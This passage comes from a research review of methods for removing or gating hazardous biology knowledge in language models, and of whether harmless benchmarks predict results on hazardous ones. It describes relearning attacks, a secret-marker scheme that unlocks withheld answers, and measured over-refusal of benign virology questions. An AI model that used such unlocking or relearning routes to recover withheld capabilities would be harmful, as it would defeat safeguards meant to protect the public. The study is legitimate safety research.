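| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16 | 1.13 | 4.69 |
| DETER | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 |

Every method hurt biology more than it hurt general subjects, which supports the critics' view that nearby subjects suffer most of the unintended damage. But the amount varied with the method and the size of the model, so it evidently isn't determined by how close two subjects are alone. For each unit of damage to medicine, document filtering did about 0.35 units of damage to biology. DETER did about 0.14, or 0.26 in the smallest models, which had 113 million weights.

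Training algorithms use running averages of past updates to shape the next one, and how these averages were kept made an even larger difference. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for learning and for suppression. When they used one set for both in a small model, the increase in loss on biology papers went from 0.57 to 25.6, while loss on general text hardly changed. On its own, the larger increase would suggest that biology and medicine are inseparable.

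DETER's main purpose was to make medicine harder to relearn. In the largest model, relearning it took about 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone, but still only about two million tokens. The researchers say their results don't establish anything about genuinely hazardous capabilities.

### Marking the text instead of removing it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, think separation is the wrong goal, because suppressing hazardous knowledge also suppresses related benign knowledge. They would let the model keep the hazardous knowledge and control when the model reveals it.

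One method further pretrains an existing model on text in which a special marker precedes each hazardous sentence. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company that runs the model never gives the marker to the public. In tests, the model refused slightly more often when the marker was typed into a question.

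Lee and colleagues used MMLU's virology questions as the nearest benign subject. The table shows results for an open model with 14 billion weights that had to write out its answers. "Usable detail" means at least one of three AI judges found something actionable, such as a procedure or quantity, in a response to a WMDP biology question.

| Model | Virology answers correct | Virology questions refused | Hazardous responses with usable detail |
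|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Marking | 29.5% | 30.1% | 6.9% |
| Refusal training only | 21.7% | 48.2% | 3.5% |
| RMU | 24.7% | 0% | 13.8% |

Marking preserved the most virology knowledge, but the model still refused almost a third of harmless questions. Ordinary refusal training was safer than marking on hazardous questions. The model trained with RMU almost never refused and gave mostly wrong answers, some of which still contained usable detail.

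To see why performance on virology questions suffers, the researchers compared the model's internal representations of virology and WMDP questions, reduced to two dimensions. The region that held 90% of the WMDP questions also held 43% of the virology questions. But WMDP's questions are only proxies for dangerous knowledge, and the dangerous details themselves might overlap less with introductory virology.

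In another experiment, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the hazardous answers used in fine-tuning were correct. Models with more hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, although the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs). Lee and colleagues conclude that a model refuses more precisely when it has the relevant hazardous knowledge.

Rathi and Radford's results appear to show the opposite. After they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model that had never been trained on medical tokens refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Such a model can easily distinguish medicine from everything else because it only has to detect unfamiliar material. But filtered models had difficulty distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious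 disease, because both were unfamiliar. A model may therefore be able to refuse a whole field without having learned about it, but it may need knowledge of both parts to refuse one part of virology and answer questions about the rest.

Marking leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights, so Lee and colleagues limit their claims to models that a company runs on its own servers and exclude attackers who have the weights.

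### How a whole discipline can mislead

As stand-ins, random birthdays may make hazardous knowledge look too easy to remove, while medicine and biology may make it look too hard. Neighbouring fields rely on a discipline's vocabulary, methods and explanations, so removing the whole discipline is bound to damage a model's knowledge of those fields. Very little else depends on a few production details. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out a fifth of their training text to remove medicine, and the details that matter most for a weapon would presumably make up a tiny fraction of that.

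The published results fit this idea. Removing biology made models worse at medicine, and removing medicine made them worse at biology. Removing weapons-related text had no significant effect on chemistry and biology scores at the setting Chen and colleagues chose. But the comparison is weak because their filter removed only a third of the measured knowledge. They also counted correct answers to school and college questions, while most of the evidence of harm from removing a discipline comes from loss, which can detect changes too small to alter a multiple-choice answer. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would remove a whole discipline from one model, remove a few narrow topics within that discipline from an otherwise identical model, and give both the same tests.

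A whole discipline such as medicine is also an imperfect stand-in for hazardous knowledge because its text is easier to identify. Medical text is simple to recognize, and a classifier for it can tolerate some mistakes at the edges. Hazardous and ordinary virology, however, belong to the same field and sometimes appear in the same paper. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of the target documents, but only by flagging many harmless ones as well. A study of medicine can therefore understate how hard it is to find the right text to remove, though it can also exaggerate how much other science depends on the missing knowledge.

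### What open research cannot test

None of this evidence covers the most dangerous material. Chen and colleagues tried to filter out real weapons information, but they measured the result with WMDP's public questions. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text they filtered out as a precaution, even though their target was only a proxy. They also note that several AI companies have mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. This secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the most dangerous details are easier to separate from ordinary science than the proxies are.

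Testing of benign knowledge also has a gap. The two studies that filtered weapons-related text tested ordinary biology at high-school or college level. Neither tested work such as designing a vaccine or tracing an outbreak, where critics expect filtering to hurt performance. Secrecy doesn't explain this gap, because such a test would require no dangerous questions.

Filtering could become more or less effective as models grow. In the experiments with medicine and with viral proteins, it had a stronger effect on larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful that a search tool supplies. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and they call for tests on models with more than seven billion.

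## Can harmless test targets be made to predict hazardous ones?

Few researchers can test unlearning on the most dangerous material, so most need harmless targets whose results carry over to it. A stand-in can be useful in this way without resembling weapons knowledge, as long as the methods that do well on it also do well on hazardous knowledge and do similar damage to the model's other knowledge in both cases.

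Suppose researchers rank $n$ methods on both targets, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the rankings agree:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 if the stand-in and the real target rank the methods in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. If the top two of four methods swap places, $\rho$ is still 0.8. But a developer who picked the best method on the stand-in would get the second-best method for the real target, which might be far worse than the best. This shortfall is called regret, and it matters more to a developer than the order of the weaker methods.

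Costs need a separate comparison. A stand-in could rank every method correctly and still make all of them look harmless.

### Harry Potter and WMDP with the same methods

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a cheaper way to write forget sets. They removed Harry Potter, WMDP biology and WMDP cybersecurity from the same two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with the same three methods. The models had learned all three subjects in pretraining, and all three tests used four-choice questions, so the comparison is unusually fair.

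The methods were RMU, ELM and RR (representation rerouting), which, like RMU, changes a model's internal representations. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini wrote 4,000 short textbook chapters for readers from elementary school to PhD level, and the researchers used the 20,000 longest sentences as the forget set.

The table shows their combined score, which is half the percentage fall in accuracy on the target plus half the percentage change in general ability. Higher scores are better. Scores are comparable only within a column. For example, Mistral was less accurate on cybersecurity to begin with, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

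| Model and method | Harry Potter | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RR | 32.6 | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| Mistral, RMU | 31.6 | 22.4 | 19.5 |
| Mistral, ELM | 22.9 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3, RR | 33.4 | 21.4 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 31.5 | 15.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 16.3 | 12.6 | 9.8 |

On Harry Potter, RR ranks first, RMU second and ELM third for both models. Three of the four WMDP comparisons have the same order, and in the fourth RMU leads RR by less than a point, so a developer who chose RR for its Harry Potter score would have lost very little on WMDP. This is some evidence that stand-ins can predict results on hazardous knowledge, but two unrelated rankings of three methods would agree one time in six by chance.

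Harry Potter was a worse predictor of how much each method would make a model forget and how much it would damage the model's other abilities. The next table shows these two effects separately. It omits two combinations because their published Harry Potter results repeat those of another forget set and don't match the combined score.

| Model and method | Harry Potter accuracy | Change in general ability | WMDP biology accuracy | Change in general ability |
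|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 71.7 → 25.4 | −1.3% | 67.5 → 30.9 | −9.4% |
| Mistral, ELM | 71.7 → 36.0 | −4.0% | 67.5 → 34.0 | −22.7% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 75.6 → 26.2 | −2.4% | 71.0 → 49.2 | +0.3% |
| Llama 3, RR | 75.6 → 25.5 | +0.6% | 71.0 → 37.7 | −4.1% |

ELM removed about as much of Mistral's knowledge of biology as of Harry Potter, but removing biology reduced general ability more than five times as much. RMU reduced Llama 3's general ability only slightly in either case, but it removed nearly all of the model's margin over guessing on Harry Potter and less than half of it on biology. Some of the published figures for general ability differ by several points from the test scores reported beside them, so only the large gaps mean much.

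The Harry Potter experiment also did not measure damage to related subjects, such as other fantasy novels. This damage was severe for cybersecurity, where ELM lowered Mistral's general ability by 6.8% but cut its accuracy in computer security from 66% to 27%, close to guessing.

The ranking also held up less well with a different kind of forget set. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with excerpts from the Harry Potter novels and with WMDP's own forget sets. RR was again the best method on Harry Potter for both models. But when they used it to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral, the model lost nearly all its ability to solve arithmetic problems, and RR scored 2.0 against 19.7 for RMU. Choosing RR based on the Harry Potter result would have led to a regret of almost 18 points. How well a stand-in predicts may therefore depend on how researchers write the forget sets as well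 as on the subject.

The researchers searched for the best settings separately for each subject, so their results don't show whether settings chosen on Harry Potter would have worked on biology.

### Rankings on TOFU and WMDP

TOFU is further from hazardous knowledge than Harry Potter is, because its facts are injected. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on both TOFU and WMDP. Most are versions of gradient ascent that differ in which tokens they penalize most. On WMDP, the paper compared the methods at about the same level of general knowledge, an MMLU score of roughly 35%.

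The published scores for the 10% TOFU task, on a Llama model with one billion weights, have a rank correlation of 0.37 with those for WMDP biology. Without one method, SCE, the correlation is 0.93. SCE penalizes only the names that a language-processing program recognizes, and it came last on TOFU but tied for first on biology. Koh and colleagues point out that the names in TOFU's answers often already appear in the question, so penalizing them achieves little. WMDP's forget sets consist of documents rather than answers, which might explain why SCE did better there.

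Dropping SCE and calling TOFU a good predictor would be a mistake, because developers most need a warning when a method is unusual. The biology ranking is also uncertain, because all eight methods scored between 36.5% and 40.6% and the sampling error on 1,273 questions is more than one percentage point. On cybersecurity, where the scores were even closer together, the correlation with TOFU was −0.20.

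Results on one TOFU task don't always predict results on another, either. With the same model, SCE ranked third of eight when the task was to forget ten authors and last when it was to forget twenty. *OFMU* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) reports that rankings can also change with the choice of authors to forget. A stand-in with rankings this unstable can't reliably predict results on a different target.

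Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, compared gradient ascent, weighted gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. On Llama 2 7B, weighted gradient ascent was best on all four TOFU measures, while NPO was best on all four WMDP measures. A developer who chose weighted gradient ascent for its TOFU results would have done modestly worse than with NPO, with a biology score of 38.4% instead of 34.7% and an MMLU score of 53.2% instead of 54.8%.

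For Qwen3 8B, whether TOFU predicted the WMDP result depends on which TOFU measure is used. Gradient ascent was clearly the worst method on WMDP biology, and the other three were within a point of one another. Gradient ascent also ranked last on TOFU when measured by how easily the forgotten answers can be extracted, but it ranked second on forget quality, where RMU ranked last.

TOFU was better at predicting whether a change to a method would help. Wu and Zhou restricted each of four methods to the 20% of tokens that seemed most important to the targeted knowledge. On both Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, this improved every method's forgetting and retention on TOFU. It also improved forgetting on WMDP biology and retention on MMLU, though one of the gains was only 0.1 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers seldom publish a proposal that fails on one of its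 two benchmarks.

They had tuned the fraction of tokens on TOFU, so at least one setting seems to have carried over, although they warn that very different data may need different settings. Settings for the strength of forgetting can transfer much less well. Koh and colleagues gave NPO's forget loss a weight of 200 for the 10% TOFU task on their smallest model, but 0.1 on WMDP. For their own method, the weight changed only from 0.06 to 0.03. Within TOFU, the best weight for NPO ranged from 0.2 to 1,000, depending on the model and the number of authors to be forgotten.

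Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report another reversal. NPO forgot much better than RMU on the larger TOFU tasks, but RMU forgot slightly better on WMDP. This is weak evidence because their figures are inconsistent. RMU's utility on the 5% TOFU task with Llama 2 7B is 0.02 in one table and 0.58 in another that averages over several choices of fictional authors.

None of these papers was designed to test whether harmless targets predict hazardous ones. TOFU and WMDP measure forgetting differently, and Koh and colleagues also used different base models for the two benchmarks. Either difference could change how the methods rank, even if the targets were equally hard to forget.

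The comparisons also don't measure whether forgetting lasts. In Deeb and Roger's tests, results on random birthdays were a poor guide to whether forgetting would last for pretrained facts.

### Synthetic facts with connections

Researchers have tried to make harmless targets more realistic by connecting them to other knowledge. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark around 120 invented professors, each with 20 facts such as a nationality, an office number and a favourite theorem. They described the professors in five documents of different styles, such as an interview or a career timeline. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and the other sixty are divided evenly among them, twelve per document.

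The task is to remove one document. The model should forget the twelve professors who appear only in it, but remember the sixty who also appear in other documents. Hazardous papers pose a similar difficulty because they repeat ordinary laboratory facts found in many harmless papers.

Because the professors are invented, Jeung and colleagues could train a reference model without the document. It scored 5.2 on the facts to be forgotten and 98.3 on the shared facts. All nine unlearning methods scored at least 24 on the facts to be forgotten and at most 74 on the shared facts. The average score on six general tests fell by at most 12%, so those tests would have missed most of the damage.

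In eight of the nine cases, the model lost a larger share of its score on the shared facts than on facts found only in the retained documents, even though it had seen the shared facts in five documents and the others in just one. Being in the forget set seems to have harmed the shared facts more than the repetition protected them.

DUSK's facts are injected, and they are connected by repetition rather than inference. A professor's office number, for example, doesn't help a model work out the professor's favourite theorem. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* uses synthetic families, where some facts can be inferred from others. To unlearn that Camila is Ana's mother, a method also has to stop the model from inferring it from the facts that identify Ana's father and his wife.

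When the rules connecting facts are exact, researchers can count the ways to deduce a target and calculate the fewest other facts that must be deleted to block them all. This minimum, which nobody knows for virology, is a baseline for measuring collateral damage. If the minimum is one and a method deletes five other facts, only four of those losses were avoidable.

With these families, the usual reference model, trained on everything except the target fact, may also still infer that fact. An unlearned model that gives the same answers may therefore be able to infer it too. To prevent this, the experimenter has to choose enough premises to leave out along with the fact.

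The drawback of this control is that the inferences are simple. A father's wife is always the child's mother in the invented family, but inference in biology usually involves uncertain steps and more background knowledge. A method could handle a few kinship rules without being any better at blocking scientific reasoning. The families are also injected, like the professors in DUSK.

### Real knowledge that is safe to publish

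Another approach is to use harmless facts that models already know. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset called Less Prominent Facts, which covers five historical topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. It has 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain. The answers are specific names, dates and places, which are hard to guess.

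Singh and colleagues chose these topics because they expect the facts to have more connections than TOFU's invented biographies but fewer than the contents of the Harry Potter series. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every one of up to 15 rewordings, with and without other questions before it. By this measure, Llama 3.2 3B knew 76% of the facts to be forgotten.

The paper's own method, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea" to the forget set while keeping its predictions on the retain set. It reduced the 76% to zero, but accuracy on retained facts fell from 60.1% to 56.0%. RMU left 12% and hardly affected accuracy on retained facts. SimNPO left 32%.

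The method that removed the most knowledge did not always have the most lasting effect. Gradient difference initially cut accuracy to 2%, but further training on unrelated text raised it to 51%. After JensUn, the same training restored only 3%. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the JensUn model on the forgotten facts from two of the topics. It correctly answered 5% of the questions about the other three topics after 200 steps, and 15% after 1,000.

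This recovery is much smaller than what Deeb and Roger found for pretrained facts, though the two tests differ in format and in how many facts were retrained. Without a reference model, it is hard to tell whether JensUn removed the facts or taught a refusal that is difficult to undo.

Less Prominent Facts is a reasonable stand-in for rare, specific details, which may be the most important part of some weapons knowledge. It represents a whole field poorly, because few of its answers help explain anything else.

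*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues) uses 200 of the world's most famous people, such as Stephen King, as unlearning targets. The experimenter gets only a name and a short description of each person, with no forget set or retain set. This is closer to the situation of a developer who can't find every source of a model's hazardous knowledge. The experimenter can, for example, have the model write what it knows about the person and use that text as the forget set.

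RWKU has 13,131 questions about the targets and 11,379 about their neighbours. Jin and colleagues found the neighbours through links on the targets' Wikipedia pages. A model made to forget Stephen King should still be able to say who played Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*. The methods tested on RWKU damaged this neighbouring knowledge. Fill-in-the-blank and adversarial questions also elicited facts that the models no longer gave in answer to plain questions. Forgetting many people at once sometimes made a model collapse.

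Jin and colleagues chose people as unlearning targets partly because a person has clearer boundaries than a hazardous ability. This makes the scores more reliable, but the test then leaves out unclear boundaries, the difficulty that critics of stand-ins care about most.

Singh and colleagues tested six methods on both Less Prominent Facts and RWKU. Five of them ranked in nearly the same order on the two benchmarks, but NPO fell from fourth to last. After NPO, the model retained 6% of the historical facts in Less Prominent Facts and 50% of the celebrity facts in RWKU. The two runs used different models, and NPO's settings damaged general answer quality much more in the historical run, so the runs traded off forgetting against answer quality differently. Even so, a developer could not have predicted NPO's result on one harmless target learned in pretraining from its result on the other.

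School subjects have the blurred boundaries that RWKU avoids. For example, the task might be to remove economics but keep econometrics. In Li and colleagues' tests with RMU, the damage to the related subject varied so much that results from one pair would poorly predict results for another. A dozen pairs might show how the damage varies with how closely the subjects are related.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) included school subjects in their tests of ECO, which uses a classifier to catch forbidden questions and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They report almost no side effects, even in closely related domains. This result shows that the classifier can tell the subjects apart, but it doesn't show that the model's knowledge of them is separable.

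School subjects are safe to publish and richly connected, but researchers who use them have no precise list of what the model should forget. For example, nobody can say exactly which parts of econometrics a student of statistics would know without having studied economics. A reference model would require pretraining without economics texts, which is expensive, and researchers would have to decide which texts to filter out.

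The table compares these targets with random birthdays and WMDP.

| Target | How the model learned it | Derivable from other facts | Reference model | Safe to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random birthdays | Injected | No | Yes | Yes |
| DUSK | Injected | No, but other documents repeat some of the facts | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic families | Injected | Yes, by exact rules | Yes, if it also lacks enough premises | Yes |
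| Less Prominent Facts | Pretrained | Mostly not | No | Yes |
| RWKU | Pretrained | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| School subjects | Pretrained | Often | Only with new pretraining | Yes |
| WMDP | Pretrained | Little, in the models tested so far | Only where developers filtered the pretraining data | Yes, after expert screening |

None of the harmless targets combines pretrained knowledge, known derivations and a ready reference model. Researchers could build one by inserting invented facts into pretraining text, as *Hubble* did with biographies. The main obstacle is the cost of training.

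### A design for the missing experiment

A research team could invent a harmless technical subject, such as the cultivation of several fictional crops, and write a few hundred facts about each. The crops would be alike in style, number of facts and difficulty of the questions. One would serve as the baseline. The model would learn its facts in pretraining from separate texts, see each fact 50 times, and have no way to infer one from another. Each of the other crops would differ from the baseline in one property:

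- **Route:** the model learns the same texts, equally often, in fine-tuning.
- **Exposure:** the model sees each fact 500 times.
- **Derivability:** the model also learns retained facts that imply each target fact by a known number of routes. The baseline crop gets equally many retained facts that imply nothing about its targets.
- **Shared text:** the target facts appear in the same paragraphs as retained facts.

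GEMMU's pairs of real and invented landmarks are a step towards this design, but they differ in several of these properties at once. The team would also need to swap the crops between conditions in repeated runs, in case one crop is easier to forget. After fine-tuning the model on the crop to be forgotten, the team should teach it more material that it is meant to retain. Otherwise a method could succeed by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning.

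The unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* would be a good starting point, because O'Brien and colleagues also trained versions without most of the biothreat text. The team could continue pretraining both the unfiltered and filtered models on general text mixed with the crops. It would also train a copy of the unfiltered model without the target facts or the premises that imply them. This copy would be the reference for the crops, and the filtered models would be an approximate reference for the hazardous knowledge. Continued pretraining differs somewhat from learning the facts from the start, so the team could train a smaller model from scratch to check whether the difference matters.

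The team would then apply about twelve methods to every crop. The methods would need to be of different kinds, because twelve variants of gradient ascent might all do well or badly on the same crops. With twelve methods, unrelated rankings would give a correlation above 0.59 or below -0.59 only about one time in twenty. For each method, the team would record three results: damage to retained knowledge at a fixed level of forgetting, damage to the nearest related facts, and recovery after retraining, minus any improvement in the reference model.

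The team would choose each method's settings on one crop, freeze them, and send the code to an institution allowed to hold a restricted set of hazardous questions, like the 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues kept private. The institution would run the methods on the unfiltered model and publish only their ranking, their regret, and the damage to harmless skills such as vaccine design. It would then retune the settings on the restricted set and repeat the test. The difference between the two runs would measure how much a developer loses by choosing settings on a stand-in.

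The institution would have to commit in advance to what counts as a good prediction, including how much the damage may differ between a harmless set and the hazardous one. If every harmless set predicted how methods rank on the hazardous set and how much damage they do, researchers could keep using the cheapest. If only the set with derivable facts did, they should stop relying on TOFU and random birthdays to choose methods for safety, and add known inferences to their test targets. If none did, the result would be harder to interpret, because hazardous knowledge might differ from all the harmless sets in some property that nobody had thought to vary. Until researchers found that property, they would have to choose methods by testing them on restricted material.
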